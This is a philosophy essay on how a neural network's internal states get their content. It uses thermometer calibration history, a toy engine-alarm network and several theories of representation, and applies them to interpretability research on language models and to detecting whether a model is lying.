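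In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to solve this problem by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should mix to a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. In that mixture a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

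In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that relied on much less theory. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another read 354. Regnault also compared two air thermometers containing air at different densities. Up to about 340 degrees, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

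In Rochford's terms, Regnault was testing the relative calibration of different devices. The test could rule out an instrument without anyone knowing the true temperature, because two thermometers that disagree can't both be right. But it could not show that the air thermometer was right, since devices can agree and still be wrong, as two engine alarms with the same 0.5-volt fault would. The NYU notes also point out that several types of thermometer might each have passed Regnault's test while disagreeing with the other types.

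Agreement between methods is better evidence when they are unlikely to share an error. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated very high temperatures from how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. That agreement mattered because there is no obvious reason why a mistake about cooling should match a mistake about the expansion of air.

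According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang sees this history as a series of steps, each of which starts from an existing standard and corrects it, rather than as a vicious circle. People first ordered things by how hot they felt. Crude instruments mostly agreed with those feelings and made the order more precise. Better instruments then let scientists test theories of heat, and the theories helped them build still better instruments. So the lack of an independent standard didn't make temperature readings arbitrary. That should encourage interpretability researchers, who have no independent way to look up what a unit represents.

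However, Regnault's test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this assumption, although it is hard to imagine giving it up. The corresponding assumption about a network is that a unit has only one content, and a critic who thinks content is indeterminate will not grant that. If one method reads the alarm's unit as 100 degrees and another reads it as 5 volts, the critic can accept both readings.

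In *Calibration* (2017), the philosopher Eran Tal describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between an instrument's final states, or indications, and features of the objects it measures. The same indication can support different measurement outcomes, or conclusions about the object, if we make different assumptions about how the instrument works. An engineer who assumes that the alarm's sensor is good will infer from an activation of 0.8 that the engine is at 100 degrees. If she knows about the 0.5-volt fault, she can correct for it and infer that the engine is at 90, but the alarm can't make that correction and will sound anyway.

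Tal's thesis, *The Epistemology of Measurement*, argues that we can judge whether an instrument is accurate, and even which quantity it measures, only relative to such assumptions. The scientists who made these assumptions about thermometers also wanted to use the readings, so they could revise what they meant by "temperature" as their instruments improved. Nobody decided what the alarm's hidden unit was supposed to indicate, so any target it has must come from something else, such as the statistics of its inputs, its training or how the rest of the network uses it.

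## What fixes the intended reading: statistics, training history and use

Several theories of content try to explain what a state is supposed to indicate when nobody has chosen a target for it. We can treat each theory as a rule that takes facts about a system and returns a content. The engine alarm is a good test case because we know exactly how it works.

### The strongest statistical link

The simplest kind of rule is the statistical one that Pollon adopted, on which a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly across all conditions. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, who proposed it, measures dependence by mutual information, which is how much we learn on average about one quantity by observing another:

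$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that $X$ has the value $x$ while $Y$ has the value $y$. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose the engine is at 60 °C half of the time and at 100 °C the other half. One time in ten, a fault makes the sensor give the voltage for the other temperature. The activation always matches the voltage, so it carries 1 bit of information about the voltage but only about 0.53 bits about the temperature. With a perfect sensor, it would carry 1 bit about each. It can never carry more information about the temperature than about the voltage, because temperature affects the activation only by changing the voltage. The rule therefore selects voltage, or gives a tie if the sensor is perfect.

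Eliasmith noticed that dependence alone would make most neurons represent the neurons that feed them, so he excludes causes inside the system, which for an animal is the whole nervous system. Under this rule, what the alarm's network represents depends on where the system ends. If the system is the network alone, the voltage comes from outside, and the network still represents it. If the system includes the wire and the sensor, the voltage is excluded, but the network then represents the temperature at the sensor's tip rather than the temperature of the engine. An animal has a more obvious boundary, but the light that a dog reflects is also outside it, so the distance problem remains.

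He also has to choose between quantities that we can calculate from one another. If we can work out both an object's position and the square of its position from some neurons, he takes the neurons to represent position, because scientists describe the world in terms of position, not its square. This doesn't help with the alarm, since voltage and temperature are both standard quantities.

Eliasmith's explanation of how a cat can trigger the dog state by mistake requires a second vehicle, one for cats. The alarm has only one unit, so there is no other state that a short circuit should have triggered instead. Eliasmith argues separately against contents like "95 degrees, or a short circuit". Such a content specifies a particular condition, and we can't measure across all conditions how strongly a state depends on something in just one of them. But this argument doesn't rule out voltage, and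 if the unit represents voltage, the short circuit causes no error.

### What training selected

Teleosemantic theories, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, use history to determine what counts as an error. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the usual example of the heart, which has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it.

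Training can play the role of natural selection here, because it keeps or changes weights according to their effect on the loss. What it selects for depends on where the labels come from. Suppose each training example for the alarm pairs a voltage with the label "sound" or "silent". The labels could come from a circuit that checks whether the voltage is above 4.5, from a mechanic with a separate thermometer, or from records of which engines suffered heat damage.

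| Training example | Voltage | Label from circuit | Label from thermometer | Label from damage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engine at 60 °C | 3.0 | silent | silent | silent |
| Ordinary engine at 100 °C | 5.0 | sound | sound | sound |
| Ordinary engine at 60 °C with a short circuit | 4.75 | sound | silent | silent |
| Racing engine at 95 °C | 4.75 | sound | sound | silent |

If we train only on ordinary engines with working sensors, the three sources give identical labels. Training uses only the voltages and the labels, so from the same starting weights it produces the same network in all three cases, and nobody could tell from the weights which source we used.

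Jerry Fodor argued that appeals to natural selection face the same difficulty. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small black pellets. Fodor thought that if all the small black things its ancestors caught were flies, selection couldn't favour "fly" over "small black thing" as the content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that selection is a causal process, and that past frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black.

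We can adapt this reply to the alarm by asking what would have changed the labels. At 5 volts, the circuit would have given the label "sound" even if the engine had been cool. The mechanic's label would have been the same whatever the sensor did. The damage record would have been different if the engine had been built to run hot. So the three training histories differ even when they produce the same numbers. The short circuit causes an error if the labels came from the thermometer or the damage records, and the racing engine causes one only if they came from the damage records.

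The short circuit and the racing engine both give 4.75 volts, so no choice of weights could make the alarm follow the thermometer labels in both cases. The labels can therefore set a standard that the network cannot meet. Millikan and Neander disagree about such standards. According to Shea, Millikan takes a state's content to be the condition that explains how acting on the state led to survival, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Neander ties content to what the animal can discriminate, so the frog is correct, because its detector is working properly and there is a small dark moving thing in front of it. Her approach would move the alarm's content back towards voltage, and Shea points out that she needs an extra principle to keep a state's content from being just its nearest cause. He also objects that her contents don't explain why a toad does badly in a place full of moving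 pellets, since a toad that represents each pellet correctly isn't going hungry because of misrepresentation.

### Information that explains success

The labels set a standard for when the alarm should sound, but they contain no information about the hidden unit. Shea's own theory connects the two through what a system's inner parts contribute to its success.

The theory has two main components. One is a task function, which is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning from different starting points and despite disturbances. It must also be an outcome that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own persistence has stabilized, or that someone designed the system to produce. The other component is a relation between internal states and the world that the system can exploit. In the simplest case this is a correlation. An internal state $F$ carries information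 about a condition $G$ if

$$P(G \mid F) \ne P(G),$$

and the system can exploit the correlation if it holds for the same underlying reason throughout the cases the system deals with. The state represents $G$ if this correlation directly explains how the system performs its task function, without our having to add that $G$ correlates with something else.

Shea's example is a machine that moves along a line to a charger. One internal quantity, $r$, tracks the machine's position, and another, $t$, is set to the charger's position when the machine first finds it. The machine's speed depends on the difference $\delta = t - r$, and it stops when $\delta$ is zero. With the charger at 10 and the machine at 4, $\delta$ is 6. If $r$ is always 3 too high, the machine stops at 7, short of the charger. The quantity $r$ also correlates with the activity of the machine's sensors, but this correlation helps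 to explain how the machine finds the charger only if we add that sensor activity correlates with position. So $r$ represents position rather than sensor activity.

If the labels came from the thermometer, the same reasoning supports reading the alarm's unit as representing temperature rather than voltage. The alarm's task is then to sound when the engine is above 90 degrees. The unit's correlation with temperature explains directly how it does this, whereas its correlation with voltage explains it only given the further fact that voltage follows temperature. The voltage correlation is stronger, but under Shea's theory a stronger correlation doesn't override a weaker one. If the labels came from damage records, the theory supports danger over temperature for the same reason. If a unit in a larger network also controlled a fan that should run at a certain temperature, its correlation with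 temperature would explain its contribution to both tasks.

Shea's theory also implies that the unit represents temperature less precisely than a thermometer does. He expects different states to have different contents when they affect later processing differently. The alarm sounds the same whether the activation is 0.75 or 0.8, so there is little reason to say that one represents 95 degrees and the other 100. Both probably represent "too hot". If the alarm got louder as the activation rose, there would be a reason to assign them different temperatures. The alarm is a marginal example for the theory, though, since little of what it does counts as robust.

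Two earlier problems look easier on this account. Lewis preferred contents that correspond to natural properties, but didn't explain why an activation should represent those. Shea can explain it, because contents have to figure in causal explanations, and a property like "hot engine or faulty sensor" is a poor cause. Newman's problem was that some relation will always give two systems the same structure. Shea allows structure to fix content only when the system exploits it. When a rat plans a route, the cells in its hippocampus that stand for nearby places tend to be active together, and the rat uses that pattern to find a short path. This singles out nearness as the relation that matters, whereas no part of the alarm uses "hotter\*".

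Some indeterminacy remains. Shea thinks there is no fact about whether the frog represents a fly or a flying nutritious object, and sees no reason to expect one in so simple a system. Content is less indeterminate in systems with more parts, because the contents of the parts have to fit together. In his example, a brain system judges the colour of a display of dots. One state could mean either "most dots are red" or "the display is mostly red", and another could mean that either the most common or the most extensive colour will earn a reward. Each reading of the first state explains the system's success only when paired with the matching reading of the second. Quine described similar compensating changes, but here success in a task limits which changes are possible.

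### Correction and community

Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) bases content on a system's ability to correct its mistakes. The system can detect from a failed prediction that it has misrepresented the world, and can then learn to represent the same thing better. On this theory the alarm represents nothing, because it makes no predictions and never changes.

We could add a second thermometer and a program that adjusts the weights whenever the alarm sounds while the engine is cool. These corrections would make the alarm follow the temperature more closely, and the system could detect a false alarm caused by a short circuit as an error. If the program checked for damage instead, the corrections would make the alarm follow danger more closely. But the second thermometer can fail too, and the program corrects the alarm only to match that thermometer's reading. So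 under the rule, we still have to explain why the content is the temperature and not the reading.

Shea objects to letting the future determine a system's functions because almost any behaviour might turn out to be useful in some circumstances, and because future benefits can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Buckner's theory largely avoids these problems because it relies on a system's present ability to detect and correct errors.

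Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), start from externalism, the view that what our words and thoughts are about depends partly on our surroundings and on other people. Putnam's story about twater is the standard argument for it. They propose removing whatever is specific to humans from existing externalist theories and applying the result to AI systems. Such a theory can easily give the alarm's output a meaning. If the manufacturer prints "ENGINE HOT" beside a warning lamp and drivers rely on it, the lamp is wrong when it lights up while the engine is cool. But nobody uses the hidden unit to communicate, so its content would have to come from its role in producing the output.

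Language models have a closer connection to a community because they learn from what people write. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces this connection from the world to the model. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes their language, which shapes the training data. Training on that data shapes the model's parameters, and these shape its hidden states. On this view, if a language model refers to anything, its reference derives from human practice. This explains how a model could be connected to the world without seeing it. But every hidden state is at the end of such a chain, so the chain alone doesn't show whether a given state represents uranium, the word "uranium" or what people tend to write about uranium.

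### A copy and an accident

The theories disagree most clearly about systems with an unusual past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman behaves as the person would, but has no history of evolution or learning.

Suppose we trained the alarm on thermometer labels. A mechanic then plugs one copy into an oil-pressure sensor by mistake. An earthquake in a workshop assembles another copy by chance and connects it to an engine's temperature sensor.

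| What fixes content | Copy on the oil-pressure sensor | Alarm assembled by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest statistical dependence | voltage or oil pressure | the same as in the trained alarm |
| Selection history | still engine temperature, so it is often wrong | nothing |
| Shea's task functions | still engine temperature | nothing until it acquires a function |
| Error correction | nothing, unless it can correct itself | nothing, unless it can correct itself |
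| Links to a community | whatever its users rely on it to show | nothing until people use it |

A copied file is less puzzling for historical theories than Swampman. The copy has its weights because training selected them in the original, much as an animal has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

Shea accepts that the accidental system has no content at first, and argues for this with two more systems that form by accident. One reliably catches moving objects, and the other reliably brushes them with the edge of its hand. A small change to the catching machine would turn it into the brushing machine. If neither has a history, we have no basis for deciding whether the altered machine is failing to catch things or succeeding at brushing them. Shea limits the conclusion to simple systems and leaves open whether an accidental duplicate of a human would have conscious thoughts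 with content.

This argument shows that success and failure need a standard, but not that only history can supply one. If the altered machine detected its misses and adjusted its reach until it caught things again, that would be a reason to call the misses failures, even if an earthquake had created the machine that day. The example therefore does not refute Buckner's approach. It is a stronger objection to a theory based on statistics alone, because the brushing machine's states could depend just as strongly on the objects' positions.

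### Applying the theories to language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could refer to things in the world without someone interpreting them. They call this the vector grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The dictionary defines each word only with other Chinese words, and a language model similarly turns vectors into other vectors.

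On one account, a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. On this account, language models easily meet the first requirement because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. A model is connected to enriched uranium, for example, through other people's testimony, as most people are.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training can meet the second requirement. The stronger one concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the judges prefer factually accurate answers, training selects internal states that help the model get facts right. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this stage is too small a part of training to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it.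 They reply that whether a model's states refer to anything is a separate question from how capable the model is, since many simple animals have states with content.

Their other argument concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Because the same situation can be described in many ways, a model that tracks whether it is raining in a story needs less memory than one that stores a separate continuation for every way of mentioning rain. They also cite Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves and developed internal states that track the board. They make this argument only for limited domains.

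Some of their conclusions contradict common assumptions. They doubt that CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, refers to things in the world, because its training rewards only correct matching. They also imagine a model that was only pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as one that was also preference-tuned. They think the first model would lack any content that the second gets from preference tuning. The two models resemble the alarms that had identical weights but labels from different sources.

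Landau and Keren also apply these theories to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the claim that large models come to represent the world in similar ways because they are all learning the structure of one reality. Its supporters compare models by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in another. Landau and Keren object that such a match doesn't show what either model represents. For example, if temperature and coolant pressure rise together in an engine, the activations of an alarm connected to a temperature sensor could perfectly match those of an alarm connected to a pressure sensor. We still wouldn't know whether either alarm represents temperature or pressure.

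They also report work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models match more often by chance and that correcting for this removed much of the apparent agreement. Landau and Keren recommend studying how particular states contribute to a model's success or failure at a task, and how later parts of the model use them. This advice follows from Shea's theory and seems good, but following it requires a description of the task.

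### How much a training objective settles

For a language model, that description usually comes from the training objective. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't examine how precise the resulting contents are, and in a footnote they dismiss traditional worries about determinacy as misguided. That may be reasonable if the question is whether a model's states refer to anything at all, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model is lying.

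We can ask what would have changed the labels in preference tuning, as we did for the alarm. A judge who wants to reward true answers can reward only those that seem true to them. If the judge wrongly believes that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, an answer that repeats the mistake will win. Changing the facts without changing the judge's opinion would leave the label as it was. The truth therefore affects the model only through the judge's opinion, just as the temperature affects the unit only through the voltage. If the model's task is to produce answers that judges prefer, Shea's theory doesn't support the reading that the model represents truth, because a correlation with the judges' opinions explains its success more directly. One could reply that the developers wanted true answers, but the content would then depend on their purposes as well as on the training.

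Pre-training has a similar gap. To predict the next word of an article by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a model has to track what the author believes, and the Earth's actual shape helps little. The board that Othello-GPT is said to represent is also less definite than it sounds. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one version on games in which a program chose legal moves at random. No physical board was involved, so this training could at most select for tracking a position in the game, which the list of moves already determines.

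Even feedback that comes directly from the world can leave a choice. Suppose we train the alarm on damage records, but count a missed warning as ten times as bad as a false one. If the probability of damage is $p$, sounding the alarm is the better policy when

$$10p > 1 - p,$$

or when $p$ is above 1/11. Just above that threshold, about ten warnings in eleven are false. We could say that the alarm represents "damage is coming" and is usually wrong, or that it represents "the chance of damage is more than 1 in 11" and is right. Shea would allow the first description, since he thinks learning can favour a system that often misrepresents when false alarms are cheap. But the loss is the same on both descriptions.

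A training objective narrows down content considerably, but often not enough to settle whether the content is a fact or a good sign of that fact. Developers can narrow it further by training on cases where the sign is misleading, provided the network has enough information to recognise them. Suppose the alarm had a second temperature sensor, and the training examples included short circuits on the first. The network would learn to use the second sensor if the labels came from a thermometer, but to ignore it if they came from the first sensor's voltage. These two histories would leave different weights, and a researcher could find the difference. Without such examples, the weights may be the same, and inspecting the network could not then reveal which labels were used. Preference tuning is likely to lack the examples that matter most for detecting deception, because judges who are wrong about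 the facts prefer the convincing answer to the true one.

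## Whether content depends on the researcher's purposes

A network's training and use can rule out many candidate contents for a unit and still leave several, yet researchers usually report just one. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that researchers choose the content that suits what they are trying to explain. If she is right, we can't find out what a unit represents by studying only the network and its history.

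### A theory and its gloss

Egan divides an account of a neural mechanism into two parts. The "theory proper" covers the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the steps and physical structures it uses, and how its states correlate with things in its normal surroundings. The "intentional gloss" is an informal description of what those states represent. Egan thinks the theory proper is enough to explain why the mechanism succeeds or fails.

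Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates this with David Marr's theory of early vision. A filter in the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, smooths out noise and finds where the intensity changes sharply. In a simplified version without the smoothing, the filter adds the values of each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. If the intensities along a line are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the results for the middle four points are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the change of sign marks the jump from dark to light.

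The same filter in an auditory system would compute the same function on sounds. It helps an animal see because, in our surroundings, sharp changes in light often occur at the boundaries of objects. The theory proper includes that correlation. Saying that the filter's output represents an edge helps readers see what the calculation has to do with vision, but in Egan's view it adds nothing to the explanation.

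Egan imagines a mechanism identical to one that detects edges on Earth, but on a planet where light behaves differently, so that its states correlate with shadows. One could accurately describe the mechanism on both planets as representing "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, but readers would need further explanation to answer their original questions. We prefer "edge" because we want to explain vision on Earth.

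She treats the frog the same way. Someone explaining how frogs fit into their environment will probably say that the frog's state represents a fly, while someone explaining how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". For the engine alarm, the weights and the sensor's formula already explain why the alarm sounds above 90 degrees and why a short circuit can set it off. Saying that the activation represents temperature doesn't help us predict anything else.

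Much remains objective on this view. The vehicles, their causes and their effects are all real. A researcher can't interpret a system's states as share prices unless they track share prices, which in practice requires a causal connection to the market. The system must also use the states in a way that helps with the task. The researcher's purposes only narrow down the interpretations that pass these tests. An edge-detecting filter can also misrepresent. If a shadow in poor light produces the state that edges normally produce, the filter computes its usual function but fails at the task of detecting what is there.

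Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't make their content depend on our interests. Egan also argues that content can't be essential to a state if the same kind of state could have had another content elsewhere. Orlandi replies that this assumes the states would be of the same kind. Even if they would be, a state could still have a content in its actual surroundings, just as a banknote has a value in this society though it would be worthless paper in another. Egan's best argument is therefore the frog example, in which several contents fit even after we fix the surroundings.

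### One population, two contents

Neuroscientists often assign several contents to the same group of neurons. Hacohen and Vishne call this content multiplicity in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* and argue that only a researcher's choice of focus can make sense of it.

Their main case is an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013). Two macaque monkeys watched a cloud of red and green dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction or colour. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, where most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. But the activity of the whole population varied with motion and colour along two roughly perpendicular directions. The researchers could read the colour from this activity even when the monkey was judging motion.

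Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let $X$ be the strength of the motion and $Y$ the strength of the colour, and suppose that the activations are

$$n_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}X + \tfrac{1}{2}Y, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}Y.$$

If the motion is 6 and the colour is 2, the activations are 4 and 2. The first neuron's activation alone doesn't determine the motion, because it would also be 4 if the motion were 2 and the colour 6. But the sum of the two activations is always the motion, and the first minus the second is always the colour.

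Hacohen and Vishne hold that to represent one thing is to represent only that thing, since a state that represents red is wrong whenever something else is there. A population can therefore have two contents only if each is relative to something different, much as a person can have two legal spouses if each marriage is recognized by a different country. Evolution might give the population two functions, with each content relative to one of them. But they argue that the two functions occur together in nature, and that only a researcher can consider one and ignore the other.

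There are two problems with this argument. First, there may be two vehicles. Hacohen and Vishne count the population as one vehicle because no single neuron carries either content, but they accept that it can misrepresent one feature while representing the other correctly. If noise raises both activations by 1, to 5 and 3, the sum misrepresents the motion, but the difference still represents the colour correctly. This is a good reason to count the two directions as separate vehicles with one content each.

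Second, even if there is only one vehicle, nobody has to choose between the contents. The population can represent motion relative to one function and colour relative to another, whichever function a researcher is studying, just as a marriage remains valid under a country's laws when nobody is thinking about that country. So the argument shows at most that content is relative to something, which need not be a researcher's interest.

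### Functions within an explanation

Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, also proposes a definition of content that refers directly to explanations. It applies to neurons an idea from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who in 1975 defined a part's function as what it does that helps to explain an ability of the whole system. A function in this sense depends on what the part can do now, rather than on its history. On Hacohen's definition, a neural component represents $X$, relative to an explanation, if it can track $X$ and the explanation adequately accounts for some ability of the system partly in terms of that tracking.

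Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads. As the head turns, fluid in the inner ear lags behind and tilts a small structure called the cupula. This bends hair cells, which change how fast certain nerve fibres fire. The firing rate is correlated with the movement of the head, the fluid and the cupula, and the reflex depends on all of them, so naming the reflex isn't enough to determine what the fibres represent. But in the standard explanation, scientists appeal to the fibres' tracking of head velocity, so relative to that explanation, the fibres represent head velocity. Damaged fibres that don't track head velocity misrepresent it, because they fail to do what fibres of that type contribute to the reflex.

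The philosopher Justin Garson objects that if functions depend on our interests, a part malfunctions whenever it can't do what we want. For example, he would like retractable metal claws, but his hands are not defective for lacking them. Hacohen replies that scientists don't decide what a part does. To call the hands defective, they would need an adequate explanation of some human ability that appeals to the claws, and there isn't one.

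That answers Garson, but Hacohen deliberately leaves "adequate" undefined. We could explain the reflex equally accurately by saying that the fibres track the fluid and that the fluid follows the head. Shea's theory gives a reason to prefer the head, because the correlation with head velocity explains the steady gaze without that extra step. If Shea is right, researchers may choose which ability to explain, but that choice settles what the fibres represent. If not, the fibres represent the head relative to one explanation and the fluid relative to the other.

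Karen Neander raised the deeper worry that this approach is circular. Researchers' aims are themselves mental states with content, so they can't give all mental states their content. Hacohen accepts this and claims only to describe how neuroscientists use the word "representation". The circularity matters less for an artificial network, provided we have some other account of how the researchers' thoughts get their content.

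### What the rest of the system can read

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that content is sometimes part of the theory proper. He accepts two conditions from Egan: scientists must use content to distinguish kinds of states, and a natural relation, not readers' convenience, must determine that content.

He finds both in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of macaque cells that respond to faces. The researchers marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and combined them into 25 dimensions of shape. They used another 25 for appearance, such as skin texture and colour, so each face is a list of 50 numbers. Each cell has a list of 50 weights, and its response depends on the dot product of the two lists, the same sum of products that a transformer uses to match a query with a key. With one dimension of each kind, a face might be (3, 5). The dot product is then 3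 for a cell with weights (1, 0), which responds only to shape, and 5 for a cell with weights (0, 1), which responds only to appearance.

Both cells compute a dot product, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao tell them apart by content. Egan could reply that multiplying by (1, 0) and multiplying by (0, 1) are different functions. Heemskerk answers that nothing in the mathematics explains why a cell has those weights, and that we have to mention shape to explain how the cell helps the monkey recognise faces. That seems right, but Egan already includes correlations with shape in the theory proper. The remaining dispute is whether a correlation that the system uses should be called "content".

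Heemskerk's second condition is more useful for our question, because it limits content by what the system can encode and decode. "Grue" applies to things seen before 2040 if they are green and to things seen later if they are blue. A system with no clock can't detect grue, so its states don't represent it. Decoding sets a similar limit. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50. The rest of the brain then can't tell the colours apart, although a researcher with an electrode can.

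Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells in the monkey brain. Heemskerk acknowledges that this shows what researchers can decode, and that further tests are needed to determine whether the brain itself decodes the same information. He also concedes that "face" is only a gloss, because the study gives no technical definition of it and no evidence that the cells encode it. This concession is large because most labels in interpretability research are ordinary words like "face" and "dog".

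In the alarm example, the decoding limit counts against assigning exact temperatures as content, whatever the researcher's purposes, and so does Shea's theory. The decoding limit doesn't favour temperature over voltage, because the same cut-off works for both. The encoding limit may even favour voltage, as Neander's theory does.

### Whether vehicles are any more definite

Egan treats vehicles as real and only their contents as dependent on our purposes. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that we can separate the two. To find a vehicle, experimenters look for neural activity that correlates with something, such as a cue or a stimulus feature, which they provisionally treat as the content. As they revise the content, they may also revise the vehicle, for example by moving from a single cell to a population. Mace and Roskies conclude that content belongs inside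 the theory, and that Egan must become either a realist about content or a pragmatist about vehicles.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue or feature is an objective fact that helps determine content but is not itself the content. A provisional label can help researchers find a mechanism without being part of the finished theory. This is a good reply about the finished theory, because how someone discovers a structure doesn't settle what the structure is. But it assumes that researchers will agree on the vehicles once they have finished.

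Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* describes rival theories that memories are stored in molecules, in connections between neurons, or in whole groups of neurons. Experimenters struggle to find out which one stores a memory, because they can't change one while holding everything else in the brain constant. They also lack a clear way to tell where a group of neurons ends, or whether adding a few neurons gives a better description of the same vehicle (the physical structure that carries the content) or picks out a new one. Mace regards both problems as underdetermination, meaning gaps in our knowledge. But Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* argues that realists rely on finding the same pattern in different systems, and that nobody has a clear measure of when two patterns are the same.

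An artificial network removes the first difficulty, because a researcher can change one activation and hold the others fixed. The second difficulty remains. If a direction mixes the activations of 1,000 units, a slightly different mixture may have almost the same effects, and someone has to decide whether it counts as the same vehicle.

### What representational talk is for

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests asking what talk of representation does for a science instead of what representation is. He answers that it lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. If you found a strange computer on a beach, you could think of its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and use what you know about logic to work out how its circuits affect one another. Similarly, we can use the geometry of a mouse's journey to model its brain. A mouse that has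 walked 3 metres east and 4 metres north is 5 metres from home, and if it heads straight back, some process in its brain probably mirrors that calculation.

This strategy can fail because the model may not match the brain. There can also be good reasons to prefer one model to another. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both the mouse's location and the direction it is about to turn. But it correlates with the turn only because mice tend to move to one side before turning, so Richmond thinks scientists have good reason to model the activity in terms of location.

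Richmond treats misrepresentation as a label for cases that depart from the pattern a scientist wants to model. If someone mistakes a perfect replica for a real face, we may or may not count this as an error, depending on which choice helps us understand the brain. This is sensible when we want to model how people recognise faces, but less helpful when we want to study the error itself, as when a network writes something false and we ask whether its internal states were also mistaken.

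### When a purpose is arbitrary

Maps show how something can depend on a purpose and still be right or wrong. The Mercator projection preserves angles, so a sailor can plot a course with a constant compass bearing as a straight line. But it makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is about 14 times larger. An equal-area projection corrects the sizes but bends most of those courses. Which map is better depends on what it is for. Once the purpose is set, a mapmaker can choose the wrong projection, and a map that puts Madagascar west of Africa is wrong on either one.

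We can treat the alarm's unit in the same way:

| What we want to explain | What an activation above 0.7 represents | Short circuit, engine at 60 °C | Racing engine, safe at 95 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the alarm detects engines above 90 °C | the engine is above 90 °C | wrong | right |
| How the network responds to its input | the wire carries more than 4.5 volts | right | right |
| How the alarm helps to prevent heat damage | the engine is in danger | wrong | wrong |

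The verdicts differ but don't contradict each other, because a state can misrepresent the temperature while correctly representing the voltage. Stating a purpose also doesn't let us assign any content we like. Relative to the first purpose, it would be false to say that the unit represents the price of cherries. Researchers who say only that the unit "represents temperature" have left out the purpose, and including it makes their claim testable.

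The choice of purpose is itself arbitrary if the system lacks the ability the researcher claims to explain. The alarm does not predict rain, for example, so an interest in how it predicts rain cannot justify reading it as a rain detector. The choice is also arbitrary if two purposes fit equally well and the research question gives no reason to prefer either. The researcher should then report the content assigned under each purpose.

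It is worse to choose the purpose after seeing which verdict it gives. After a false alarm, a manufacturer could avoid blame by claiming that the unit represents voltage and so made no mistake. The choice is less arbitrary if something other than the preferred verdict determines it, such as what drivers need to know, or a correction process in the device that reduces one kind of error. Someone checking a language model for deception already has such a purpose, which is to learn whether the model's internal states track what is true or only what its readers will believe. If an answer turns out to be false, a developer who then claims that the state behind it tracks what readers will believe can make that state look accurate.

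## Testing whether relations among neurons determine content

Anyone who wants content to be independent of researchers' purposes could look for it in the relations among a network's units. Newman objected that some relation will always match the structure of what is represented, but in an artificial network we can specify the relation in advance and then measure it.

Suppose a network has one unit for cats, one for dogs and one for cars, and we have lost track of which is which. We can still measure how similar any two units are. We know from other networks that cat and dog units have a similarity of 0.8, and that each has a similarity of 0.1 to the car unit. Two of the six ways to label our units fit these similarities. We can tell which is the car unit, but we can swap "cat" and "dog" without changing any of the similarities. If the similarity between dog and car were 0.2, only one labelling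 would fit. Relations can therefore single out a labelling only if they are asymmetrical, meaning that any relabelling would change at least one of them.

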